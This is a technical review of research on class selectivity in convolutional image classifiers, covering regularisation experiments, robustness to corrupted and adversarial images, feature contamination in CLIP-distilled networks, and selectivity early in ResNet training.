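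The effect of penalising selectivity also depended on layer depth. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised only the first three layers, accuracy rose in ResNet18 and hardly changed in ResNet20. Penalising only the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point, and only for small values of α, and lowered ResNet20's accuracy. Class selectivity thus seems more useful near the output, where channels are also more selective.

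### More selective networks

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all four networks. In ResNet18, the drop was statistically significant at α = 0.1, the smallest value tested, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. ResNet20's accuracy fell faster as α increased.

Leavitt and Morcos describe ordinary networks as "perched precariously at a performance cliff". For ResNet18, the slope near α = 0 is gentler than that suggests, and accuracy collapsed only at larger values of α. At α = −2, where selectivity was penalised, accuracy was between the baseline of 51.57% and the maximum of 53.60%. At α = 2, where selectivity was rewarded, accuracy was about 6 points lower than at α = −2, so it must have been roughly 46 to 48%, which is 4 to 6 points below the baseline.

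The reward might have damaged the networks in ways that have little to do with selectivity, and Leavitt and Morcos tested three of them.

A channel is dead if its ReLU outputs zero for every training image. The ReLU's slope is then zero for all of those images, so training can no longer change the channel. In ResNet20, stronger rewards for selectivity produced more dead channels, which would reduce the network's capacity. The researchers repeated the experiment with a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs. No channels died, but accuracy still collapsed. In ResNet18, dead channels never exceeded 3%, even at the largest values of α.

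At α = 0.7, when ResNet20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy, most of its channels still responded to over 80% of the images. The reward had therefore not made most channels respond to only a few images, which would have raised the index. In ResNet18, channels that were silent for at least half of the images exceeded a tenth of the total only at α = 10 and above.

The reward for selectivity may cause a little of the accuracy loss by locking channels into the classes they prefer at the start of training. Phasing the reward in over the first five epochs reduced the loss slightly. However, nearly every channel changed its preferred class at least once during training, at every value of α. In ResNet18, channels changed class about as often at α = 0.1 and 0.2 as with no reward, although accuracy was already lower at those values.

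Accuracy might also fall because the regulariser rewards selectivity without encouraging different channels to prefer different classes. With ten classes and 512 channels, the mean index would be 1 if every channel responded only to frogs, but the network could then only tell frogs from everything else. The cross-entropy works against this extreme, but too many channels might still prefer the same classes, which could lower accuracy even if a balanced set of equally selective channels would work well. Counting how many channels prefer each class at each value of α would test this.

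### Did selectivity move into combinations of channels?

A network penalized for class selectivity in single channels could still keep directions in activation space that respond to one class, as long as they don't line up with the channel axes. Rotating a layer's activations would move selectivity off those axes without losing any information. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

The first was canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, which compares the activations of two networks on the same images. It finds weighted sums of channels in one network that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other. The version they used converts the correlations into a distance, which is zero if one layer's activations can be turned into the other's by rotating them, stretching them or applying any other reversible linear transformation, with or without added constants.

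Two networks never match exactly, because they start from different random weights. Leavitt and Morcos therefore compared the distances among the 20 networks trained with the same penalty (190 pairs) with the distances between those networks and the 20 unpenalised ones (400 pairs). If the penalty only rotated the activations, the two sets of distances should be similar. Instead, the distances between penalised and unpenalised networks were larger at every tested α in ResNet20, and at every α except −0.1 in ResNet18. These distances grew with the strength of the penalty.

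This makes a pure rotation unlikely, but it doesn't show that the difference is lost selectivity, because CCA responds to any change in what a layer represents. A penalised network could keep all its selective directions, rotate them and change something else. The comparison also omits the distances among the unpenalised networks. If unpenalised networks differ more from one another than penalised ones do, the distances between the two groups could be larger for that reason alone.

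In the second check, the researchers searched each layer for the set of perpendicular axes that gave the highest mean selectivity index on the validation images, then measured the index along those axes on the test images. They required the axes to be perpendicular because otherwise the best solution would be to repeat the single most selective direction. Rotated activations can be negative, so they subtracted the minimum along each axis before computing the index.

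In both networks, the highest mean index found fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty reduced selectivity along other directions as well as along the channel axes. This check also helps with added constants, because subtracting the minimum removes them.

The index along the best axes was always higher than the channels' own index. Leavitt and Morcos expected this, since the search is meant to give an upper bound. But some of the gap may come from subtracting the minimum. The channel that outputs 11 and 10 has an index of 0.03, and subtracting its minimum of 10 raises the index to 0.38 without any rotation. Applying the same subtraction to the original channels would show how much selectivity the rotation itself recovers.

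The search can't rule out a few very selective directions, because it averages selectivity over all directions. If a layer of 512 channels had ten perfectly selective directions and no selectivity in the other 502, the mean would be only 0.02, yet ten directions are enough to classify CIFAR-10. The result is also not a strict upper bound, since the search stops after at most 3,500 steps and may miss better axes.

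In the last two convolutional layers of both networks, however, the highest mean index was about the same with and without the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being close to the output protects these layers from the penalty. If the index of the individual channels did fall there, at least some of their selectivity had moved into combinations of channels, which the checks were meant to rule out. This would make sense, because the output layer needs a direction for each class in the activations it receives.

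### What "neither necessary nor sufficient" means

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for these networks to classify images. The claim that it is unnecessary is well supported if it means that single hidden channels don't need their usual amount of selectivity, since reducing the mean index by a factor of 2.5 or more lowered accuracy little or not at all. It is less clear that networks could do without class selectivity altogether. Accuracy eventually fell in every network with further reductions, the output layer stayed selective throughout, and the layers before it still had selective directions.

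"Not sufficient" has a weaker meaning here than in logic. The experiments show that raising the index with this regulariser doesn't improve accuracy and usually lowers it. A network of highly selective channels might still classify well, depending on which classes the channels prefer and how well they cover all the classes.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) cites the experiments to argue that selectivity isn't needed for good performance, and treats the concept detectors of Network Dissection as another case of the same property. But the conclusion applies only to class selectivity, and a network with little of it may still have many channels that detect edges or wheels. The paper also lists dropout among the techniques that reduce selectivity without reducing performance, although dropout lowered the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet by 2%.

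These results also don't conflict with the large class drops after ablation, which show only what an already trained network depends on. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that unselective channels may be useful in combination because of how they correlate. They don't explain why selectivity emerges if networks don't need it. Timing may be part of the answer, since Ranadive and colleagues found that even a very strong penalty on selectivity does little harm if it starts after the first epochs.

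The experiments cover four networks and two datasets of small images. Leavitt and Morcos warn that the results may not hold for more natural images or other tasks. They later used the same regulariser to study how selectivity affects robustness to altered images.

### Networks with channels assigned to classes

Some researchers assign channels to particular classes when they design a network. If these networks performed as well as ordinary ones or better, that would be evidence against the finding that more selectivity is harmful.

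In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020), Liang, Ouyang and colleagues changed only the last convolutional layer and trained all the layers by ordinary backpropagation. They added a gate, a table with a value between 0 and 1 for each pair of filter and class. In some epochs, the network multiplied each filter's output by its gate value for the correct class, so only filters assigned to that class could contribute. The gate values and the weights were learned together, with a penalty that kept most gate values small. In the other epochs, and always at test time, the network ran without the gate.

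The forward-only networks from June 2026 assign channels to classes in every layer. Each layer learns from its own classification loss, without backpropagation. It has a table with one row per channel and one column per class, and each row adds up to 1. To score a class, the layer multiplies each channel's pooled activation by the channel's entry for that class and adds up the results. One extra term in the loss pushes each channel to concentrate on a few classes, and another pushes different classes to use different channels. The network combines the scores from all layers, giving more weight to layers that did better on validation images.

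Loverich (2026), in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, assigns each filter to a class before training. The CIFAR-10 network has three convolutional layers with 128 filters for each of the ten classes, and it predicts the class whose filters are most active over all layers. When the answer is wrong, or right by too small a margin, training strengthens the connections into the correct class's filters and weakens those into the filters of the strongest wrong class. It uses a Hebbian rule, which changes each connection according to the product of the activities at its two ends, and computes no gradients. Filters can still receive input from other classes' filters, so a filter assigned to cats can use the output of filters assigned to dogs.

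| Network | Dataset | Accuracy with assigned channels | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 91.92% | 91.69% |
| Liang and colleagues, ResNet18 | ImageNet | 67.84% | 69.76% |
| Liang and colleagues, ResNet152 | Six animals from PASCAL VOC | 85.18% | 84.47% |
| Forward-only, 17 layers | CIFAR-10 | 89.37% | 94.03% |
| Forward-only, 17 layers | CIFAR-100 | 63.52% | 70.70% |
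| Forward-only, 17 layers | Tiny ImageNet | 49.87% | 61.8% |
| Loverich, 3 layers | CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | No matched network |

Only Liang and colleagues compare the same architecture with and without a gate that assigns channels to classes, using the same basic training method. On CIFAR-10, the gate raised their mutual-information measure of class-specificity from 0.11 to 0.16, while accuracy changed by 0.23 points, or 23 images in 10,000. This is a counterexample to the idea that any increase in class-specificity must lower accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos had found an immediate loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 even when they rewarded selectivity only in the last three layers. One likely reason for the difference is that the gated network must still classify correctly using only the channels assigned to the right class, so every class needs useful channels of its own. The selectivity reward doesn't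 require this. On ImageNet, where 1,000 classes share 512 channels, the gate lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

Forward-only training was much less accurate than ordinary training on all three datasets in the table, though tripling the number of channels raised its CIFAR-100 accuracy to 69.74%, within a percentage point of the ordinary result. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the forward-only network did slightly better than the ordinary one. The gap on harder datasets can't be attributed to assigning channels alone, because the networks were also trained without backpropagation and the ordinary figures come from other studies.

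Among forward-only networks, an earlier design with a fixed group of channels for each class reached 86.22% on CIFAR-10, 53.09% on CIFAR-100 and about 41% on Tiny ImageNet. Learning the assignments instead improved accuracy on all three datasets. In a four-layer network, switching from fixed groups to a learned table of assignments raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 79.49% to 84.01%, and adding both terms that encourage specialisation raised it to 84.17%. In the two deeper networks, the terms added between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Most of the improvement therefore came with letting classes share channels, although the new design also changed how the network pools and normalises activations. This fits the finding of Leavitt and Morcos that strict selectivity lowers accuracy. However, the small gains from the extra terms suggest that mild pressure to specialise can help if it also spreads the channels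 over the classes.

Loverich's result is weaker evidence of how much accuracy a network loses when its channels are assigned to classes. Liang and colleagues' ResNet20 reached 91.69% on the same dataset with ordinary training, but it differs from Loverich's network in both architecture and learning rule. Loverich also cites a forward-only method that learns its features without labels and reaches 80.75% with a separately trained classifier, almost the same as the class-assigned network.

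Assigning a channel to a class doesn't guarantee that it will respond selectively. In Loverich's CIFAR-10 network, each first-layer filter was assigned to a class but covers only 3 × 3 pixels. Predictions based on that layer alone were right for only 11.19% of test images, compared with 10% expected by chance. The second layer alone reached 32.56% and the third 72.01%.

These networks therefore don't contradict Leavitt and Morcos. They show that networks with channels dedicated to classes can classify fairly well, but not that dedication makes them more accurate than ordinary networks. To test that directly, one could train one architecture by backpropagation with the June 2026 specialisation terms at several strengths, and record the selectivity index, the number of channels preferring each class and the accuracy.

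## Selectivity and robustness to altered images

A classifier that does well on clean photographs may fail on slightly altered ones. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos used their selectivity regulariser to test whether class selectivity affects this. Less selective networks were more robust to noise, blur and bad weather, but more vulnerable to changes designed to cause errors.

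### Two kinds of alteration

Average-case alterations are made without using information about the network. The test sets CIFAR10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C contain ordinary test images altered in this way at five levels of severity. The alterations include several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression.

Worst-case alterations, or adversarial attacks, are small changes computed from the network itself. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value and moves each value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

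x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping every pixel value within ε of the original.

A small change to an image can lower a class score much more when it follows the gradient than when it is random. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of them, with weights of equal size w, some positive and some negative. If each value moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by √12,288 · εw, or about 111εw. When every value moves by ε in its worst direction, the effects add up to 12,288εw.

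### What lower selectivity did

ResNet18's average accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C rose from 13.5% without the regulariser to 17% with a fairly strong penalty on selectivity (α = −2). The penalty's effect on clean accuracy explains only part of this gain, because the network also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, at least 31% compared with 26% without the penalty.

On Tiny ImageNet-C, penalising selectivity helped ResNet18 on all 15 types of corruption and ResNet50 on 14 of the 15. On CIFAR10-C, it helped ResNet20 on 14 of the 19 types, but this result is weaker than the count suggests because some types are closely related, such as Gaussian noise and speckle noise. Rewarding selectivity either made no difference or lowered accuracy on corrupted images, and accuracy fell more for ResNet20 than for ResNet18.

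Under FGSM and PGD attacks the order reversed, and the more selective networks kept more of their accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowers clean accuracy, so a more selective network can be more accurate under attack only when the attack is strong enough for its smaller loss to outweigh its lower starting accuracy.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* describes this as improved robustness to gradient-based attacks. A network can resist such attacks because its gradients have become uninformative, a problem called gradient masking, and still be vulnerable to other attacks. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by testing the other networks with attacks computed on the unpenalised ones. At high intensities the selective networks still did better, so masking can't be the whole explanation. However, attacks work best on networks that resemble the one they were computed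 on, and the selective networks may have resembled it less. An attack that uses no gradients would be a cleaner test.

### Training for robustness changes selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos also tested the reverse by training networks to be robust and then measuring their selectivity. AugMix, which improves robustness to corruption by training on blends of randomly altered copies of each image, lowered the mean selectivity index about as much as a weak penalty on selectivity would. Training on PGD attacks raised the index, but it also produced dead channels, which count as 0 and partly offset the increase. When dead channels were excluded, stronger attacks in training led to higher selectivity.

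These results are consistent with a causal link in both directions, although each training method changes much besides selectivity. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) suggests how adversarial training might raise the selectivity index. In the layer before the classifier of an ordinary ResNet-18, attacked images tend to activate channels that count against the correct prediction. Adversarial training suppresses these channels on attacked images and strengthens those that support the prediction. If adversarial training has a similar effect on clean images, each channel would respond less to the classes it counts against, and its index would rise.

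The trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to other image changes can also have causes other than a change in class selectivity. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that adversarial training can make networks rely more on spurious features, such as a background that usually accompanies an object. Their accuracy then falls on test images where that background is missing.

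### How evenly channels respond to small changes

To explain the trade-off, Leavitt and Morcos examined how sensitive each channel is to the pixels. For a given image, the gradient of a channel's activation with respect to the pixels shows how small changes to the image would change the activation, and a larger gradient means the channel is more sensitive. In highly selective networks, this gradient varied more from image to image and from channel to channel.

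They infer that channels in less selective networks take part more consistently, which gives an attacker a larger "attack surface". A calculation shows how this could produce both parts of the result. Suppose an alteration changes 100 channels of a less selective network by 0.08 each and four channels of a selective network by 0.5 each, and that all the channels affect the class score equally.

| Network | Channels moved | Typical change in score, random directions | Change in score, all in the worst direction |
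|---|---|---|---|
| Less selective | 100, by 0.08 each | √100 × 0.08 = 0.8 | 100 × 0.08 = 8 |
| More selective | 4, by 0.5 each | √4 × 0.5 = 1 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |

Random changes do slightly less damage in the less selective network than in the more selective one because they largely cancel, but an attack that aligns them does four times as much. These numbers are invented, and a real attacker may not be able to push 100 channels in the worst direction at once. The attack surface is an interpretation of the measured variability of the gradients.

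The measurement may also partly reflect how often channels are silent. After a ReLU, a channel that is zero over its whole map usually has a gradient of zero. If a channel is active for 10% of images and has the same gradient size for each of those images, the standard deviation of that size over the full set is three times its mean. For a channel active for 80% of images, the standard deviation is half the mean. This difference would appear even if neither channel had any class preference. Comparing channels that are active equally often would show whether selectivity has an effect beyond that of how often a channel is active.

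### How many dimensions an alteration shifts

The other explanation concerns the number of dimensions in which a layer's activations vary. Principal component analysis finds the direction in activation space with the most variation, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The layer's dimensionality is the number of these directions needed to account for most of the variation. For example, if a layer has 512 channels that always rise and fall together, one direction is enough.

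Leavitt and Morcos found that less selective networks had higher dimensionality in their early layers. Attacks increased early-layer dimensionality more than corruptions did. The researchers also measured the dimensionality of the change in activations, subtracting each image's original activations from those of its altered copy. Reducing selectivity increased this dimensionality for both attacks and corruptions, but notably more for attacks.

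Rotating a layer's activations or adding constants to its channels can lower the selectivity index without changing the layer's dimensionality. The measured link between dimensionality and selectivity therefore does not follow from their definitions, and the penalty must also have changed the early layers in some other way.

The claim that the extra dimensions cause the vulnerability to attacks is again an inference. The number of dimensions does not measure how far the activations move, since multiplying every shift by ten leaves it the same. Attacks might also spread over more dimensions because each is computed for a single image, while a corruption such as lower contrast changes all images in much the same way. They could do so even if this had nothing to do with their success. One could test the explanation by attacking networks trained to have the same selectivity but different early-layer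 dimensionality.

### Learning features that have nothing to do with the label

Networks also fail on uncorrupted images, such as sketches of objects when they were trained only on photographs. The usual explanation is that they rely on features spuriously correlated with the label. Zhang and colleagues argue that networks also learn features uncorrelated with the label because their neurons are class-selective. They call this feature contamination.

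They started with CLIP models, which are unusually robust to such shifts. For each one, they trained a student network with the same architecture and random starting weights to reproduce the CLIP model's output on ImageNet's training images. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's output and tested both networks on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, including sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions.

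| Architecture | ImageNet: CLIP | ImageNet: student | Shifted sets: CLIP | Shifted sets: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 69.9% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 72.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-50x16 (larger) | 80.2% | 79.7% | 60.6% | 48.3% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 79.4% | 73.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |

The three ResNet students nearly matched CLIP on ImageNet but fell 8 to 12 points behind on the shifted sets. The transformer student's results are harder to interpret because it was already worse on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the gap, since any in CLIP's output should affect both teacher and student. This argument isn't conclusive, because a student could match CLIP's output on ImageNet by relying on cues CLIP doesn't use.

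Their theory covers a two-layer ReLU network that separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each input is a sum of core features, whose sign depends on the class, and background features, which are independent of it:

x = Σ_core y · z_j · m_j + Σ_background z_j · m_j

The feature vectors m_j are perpendicular to one another, and their strengths z_j are random numbers between 0 and 1. In the shifted test data, the background strengths lie between −1 and 0 instead. The core features alone are enough to identify the class in both cases.

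The contamination arises in three steps:

1. Random starting weights make some neurons slightly favour one class, and training strengthens the preference until each of these neurons is active for almost every example of that class and almost none of the other.
2. Each training step changes a neuron's weight on a background feature in proportion to the average of z_j over active examples, counting its own class as positive and the other as negative. Because the neuron is active mostly for its own class, the two parts don't cancel and the weight grows.
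3. When the background strengths turn negative, they lower the neuron's input. If the input falls below zero, the ReLU also deletes what the neuron had learned from the core features.

For example, suppose the classes are equally common, the average z_j is 0.5, and a neuron is active for 90% of its own class and 10% of the other. If its activity is unrelated to z_j, the average in the second step is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2. The average would be 0 for a neuron active equally often for both classes, and also for a neuron without a ReLU, because every example would count. Zhang and colleagues prove that the ReLU network reaches almost no error on data like its training data while its error on the shifted data stays large, and that a linear network doesn't accumulate background features.

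If this carries over to deep networks, penalising selectivity may also have helped against corruption because less selective neurons learn fewer features that are irrelevant to the label. The two sets of experiments don't establish this, because Zhang and colleagues didn't vary selectivity. Their shift is also harsher than most corruptions, since it reverses the sign of every background feature.

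### Selectivity in CLIP's students

Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in deep networks using their variant of the selectivity index, (μ_max − μ̄) / (|μ_max| + |μ̄|), where μ̄ is the mean over all classes. They averaged it over the outputs of the last pooling layer in the ResNet-50 student and over the GELU outputs in the last block of the transformer student. Morcos and colleagues designed the original index for convolutional channels rather than these outputs. Both students were considerably more selective than networks with random weights, and their selectivity dropped on shifted data.

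The drop fits the theory, but it could also occur if the theory were wrong, because any network that confuses classes more often on shifted images is likely to have class means that lie closer together. One would also expect almost any successful training to raise selectivity above that of a random network. Comparing each student with its CLIP teacher would be more informative, because the two differ in robustness.

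The one such comparison for activity is by Zhang and colleagues, who found considerably denser activation in the first residual block of CLIP's ResNet-50 than in its student's, even on ImageNet, where the two models are about equally accurate. They conjecture that training on diverse images keeps irrelevant features but represents them more linearly, so that they interfere less with useful ones. Consistent with this, a linear classifier told photographs, paintings and cartoons apart with an error of 0.19% from the output of a CLIP ResNet-50, compared with 1.02% for a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way. When classifiers were trained to recognise objects in those three styles and tested on sketches, CLIP's was also more accurate, at 85.7% against 76.5%. But CLIP's training data were also much larger and more varied, so these results can't isolate the role of linearity.

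### Work on newer networks

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the class selectivity of a newer network and measured its robustness to altered images. Dravid and colleagues assessed selectivity in newer vision models, partly by asking a vision-language model whether a single visual feature explained the 20 images that most activated a neuron. This tests visual consistency rather than class selectivity, because a neuron that responds only to stripes would pass without favouring any class.

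Recent work on adversarial attacks has focused instead on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so their directions overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that an attack can change one feature by perturbing many unrelated features that overlap with it. For example, if seven features point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, neighbours are 51 degrees apart, and increasing one feature by 1 increases the measured value of each neighbour by 0.62. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies this in vision transformers by inserting a narrow layer before the classifier to control how much the features must overlap.

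*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained toy models represent fewer features than ordinarily trained ones, dropping those that interfere more with others. If something similar happens in image classifiers, each channel would have fewer features to represent and might respond to fewer classes. This could explain why PGD training raised the selectivity index in 2020. Measuring the index and the overlap between features in the same networks, before and after adversarial training, would test this explanation.

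## Selective channels in the first epochs of training

Leavitt and Morcos did not explain why networks learn class selectivity if they can do without most of it. Ranadive and colleagues looked for the answer early in training, because earlier studies had removed channels only from fully trained networks and usually kept the strength of the selectivity regulariser constant. They trained their ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs with batches of 256 images, and computed the selectivity index on the validation images at every epoch, counting the randomly initialised network as epoch 0.

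### A peak in the first epoch

In modules 4 to 6, the average selectivity index rose sharply during the first epoch, fell over the next two to five epochs, and then slowly approached a final value. Only module 7, the last one, roughly followed the course that Ranadive and colleagues had expected, in which selectivity, like accuracy, rises quickly and then levels off. The final index was between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5, about 0.4 in module 6, and about 0.7 in module 7. An index of 0.4 means that a channel responds 2.3 times as strongly to its top class as to the average of the others, and at 0.7 it responds nearly six times as strongly.

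To time the rise more precisely, they saved the network after every 1,000 batches of 128 images. The index had risen in every module by the second save, after 256,000 images, or a fifth of the training set.

Chance could account for part of the peak in average selectivity, because channels that rarely respond score high by luck. If channels respond rarely for a time early in training, the average index would rise and fall even if their class preferences didn't change. Recomputing the index with shuffled labels at each epoch would show how much of the peak is due to chance.

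The peak also depends on the architecture. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, selectivity rose early only in modules 6 and 7, although all the modules ended at about the same values as in ResNet-50. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that this may be because the smaller networks have fewer layers and channels.

Selectivity for simpler features can develop differently. *IRIS* (2026) tracks how selectively neurons respond to edges at particular angles during the training of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer. Early and middle layers gained orientation-selective neurons, while deep layers lost them.

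### Removing channels at different stages

At several points in training, Ranadive and colleagues progressively removed channels from one module, either starting with the most selective or in random order. Early in training, a network is less accurate even with all its channels, so they rescaled every accuracy curve to run from 0 to 100 before comparing the areas under the curves.

| Module | Harm from removing selective channels first | Order that did more harm |
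|---|---|---|
| 4 | Greater early in training than late | Random, at every epoch |
| 5 | No clear trend | Random, at every epoch |
| 6 | Greater early than late, with the strongest trend | Random, at every epoch |
| 7 | Large throughout training | Selective first |

Removing random channels did about the same relative harm throughout training. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective channels support the network's decisions more in the first epochs than later. The comparison with random removal weakens this result, because in modules 4 to 6, removing the most selective channels did less harm than removing random ones even during the peak, and the gap then widened.

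The gap could also widen because the ranking picks out different kinds of channels as training proceeds. If most channels are selective in the first epoch, sorting them by selectivity index may give a nearly random order. Later, the highest-ranked channels might mostly be weakly active ones, which Hayne and colleagues found to matter little in trained networks. Removing selective channels would then appear to become less harmful, even if they had never had a special role. Comparing selective and unselective channels with the same average activity at each epoch would test this.

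The rescaling also means that "more harm" is relative to the accuracy before removal. If accuracy is 20% after the first epoch and 75% at the end of training, halving it is a drop of 10 percentage points after the first epoch and 37.5 at the end, but both count as a fall from 100 to 50.

### Penalising selectivity from different starting points

To test causation, Ranadive and colleagues used Leavitt and Morcos's regulariser with a strong penalty (α = −20) and varied when it was active during training. They applied it only to modules 4 to 6 because they already considered selectivity in module 7 important.

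| When the penalty was on | Accuracy compared with no penalty |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onwards | Clearly lower, and still lower after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | Nearly the same |
| For the first four epochs only | Lower at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |

Applying the penalty from epoch 0 prevented the early peak. It also lowered accuracy on both the training and validation images, so the network had trouble fitting even its training data. Starting the penalty one epoch later avoided nearly all of this loss in accuracy.

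Starting the penalty at epoch 0 did more harm when the penalty was stronger. At α = −1, it made little difference. At −5, the networks penalised from epoch 0 did worse than those penalised from epoch 5, and at −10 and −20 they did much worse.

ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse when the penalty of −20 started at epoch 0 than when it started at epoch 5. But modules 4 and 5 of these networks have no early peak for the penalty to suppress. Either suppressing the peak in module 6 is enough to cause the damage, or the penalty does harm in some other way.

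Raising selectivity for the first four epochs, with α = 10 or 20 in modules 4 to 6, brought the index close to 1 and made the networks do much worse than normal. Milder rewards (α = 1 and 5) in all modules also lowered accuracy, even when they lasted only one epoch. Ranadive and colleagues infer that a network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity by itself. The result at α = −1 is a reason to doubt this, because it suggests that networks can tolerate at least a mild push below their usual level.

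Ranadive and colleagues also counted how often the networks predicted each class on the validation images. A balanced network would predict each of the 1,000 classes 50 times. Penalising selectivity and rewarding it both concentrated the predictions on a few classes more than usual in the first epochs. They suggest that a network without selective channels has difficulty learning and so overfits to a few classes. But the imbalance could equally result from slow learning, since a network that can't yet recognise most classes may give the same few answers for many images.

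### Shortcuts in a nearly linear network

Ranadive and colleagues propose that a ResNet is close to linear when training starts, and that all its layers learn class-selective features together. Later layers can then rely on selective channels in earlier ones, whose activity reaches them through the shortcuts around each block. For example, a channel in module 4 that responds to patches of orange might raise the score for "goldfish" almost directly. This would be crude, because oranges and basketballs would also activate the channel. As later layers learn better features, the network would need the early channel less, and the channel's selectivity could fall.

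Their evidence for near-linearity comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). For each layer, one computes a table K of the similarity between every pair of images, using the inner product of their activations. A second layer gives another table, L. After centring both tables, CKA compares them entry by entry:

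CKA = Σ K_ij · L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 if two layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and near 0 if their arrangements are unrelated. In six ResNet-50s, the CKA between module 4 and the later layers, including the classifier, was high for the first few epochs and then fell to a low level. All the other pairs of modules followed a similar pattern.

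High similarity between layers is only indirect evidence of linearity. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that a high CKA means two layers preserve similar geometry, but doesn't establish that one copies the other. CKA can also be well below 1 when the relation is linear. If a layer has two uncorrelated features of equal variance and the next layer multiplies one of them by 10, the step is linear, but the CKA is only 0.71.

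Similarity between the input images can also produce a high CKA. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two ResNets after randomising their weights with heavy noise. The CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained ResNet and a copy fine-tuned on another dataset. Images with similar pixels had similar activations in both random networks, which was enough to produce the high CKA. Correcting for pixel similarity lowered the CKA to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. The layers of an untrained ResNet-50 may resemble one another for the same reason. If so, the resemblance would fade as training makes activations in the later layers depend less on pixel similarity.

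CKA can also miss large differences. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted principal components from a layer's activations, starting with the smallest. Almost all the components had to be deleted before CKA showed a larger difference between the original and reduced activations than between two networks trained from different random weights. A few dominant directions, such as overall brightness, could therefore keep CKA high between layers that differ in most other ways.

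There is better evidence that early learning is nearly linear. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's information about the label a linear classifier could account for. In one task, a convolutional network had to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When the network first performed as well as the linear classifier, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the label. An equally informative random classifier accounted for only 31%. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes the same progression from linear functions to more complex ones.

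Nakkiran and colleagues warn that the network's decision boundary may still be complex at this stage, even though its predictions mostly match those of a linear classifier. In their main experiments, they used two-class tasks and small training steps, and did not examine selective channels. A linear classifier does poorly on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a ResNet-50 probably becomes more accurate than one well before the end of the first epoch.

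The claim that selective channels serve as shortcuts has less support than the claim of near-linearity. If later layers relied mainly on selective channels in modules 4 to 6, removing those channels during the peak should do more harm than removing random ones, but it did less harm. One could test this more directly by removing the shortcuts from module 4 in a network saved after 2,000 batches and checking whether the classes that the module's selective channels favour lose the most accuracy.

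### What else a strong penalty could disrupt

The causal test can't separate the effect of reduced selectivity from the penalty's other effects early in training. For example, the penalty can outweigh the classification loss from the start. A network that gives equal probability to all 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, and at α = −20, a mean index of 0.35 adds as much as 7 to the loss.

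The size of the penalty alone can't explain the damage, because the same penalty is nearly harmless when it starts at epoch 1. But by then the network has useful features, and its channels can lower their selectivity index without losing information by adding a constant to their activations. A network with random weights has to learn its features while the penalty pushes every channel towards uniform responses, which may be much harder whether or not early features need to be class-selective.

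Leavitt and Morcos computed the index on each training batch, with about 20 images per class for ResNet18. If Ranadive and colleagues did the same with their batches of 256, a typical batch would include only about 226 of the 1,000 classes. About 198 of those would have a single image, so most "class means" would be the channel's response to one image.

The earlier approximation for chance scores gives an index of roughly 0.6 in such a batch for a channel with no class preference whose standard deviation equals its mean, counting only the classes present. Shuffling the labels within the batch would hardly change the penalty, since most images would still be alone in their class. The regulariser would therefore mostly penalise channels for responding differently to different images. This would lower class selectivity, but it would also suppress any other feature that distinguishes images,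 such as an edge or a texture.

A useful control would penalise variation in channel activations between images without using labels, starting at epoch 0 and at a strength that slows learning of the training images as much as the selectivity penalty does. If validation accuracy and selectivity followed the same course under both penalties, there would be little reason to give class preference a special role.

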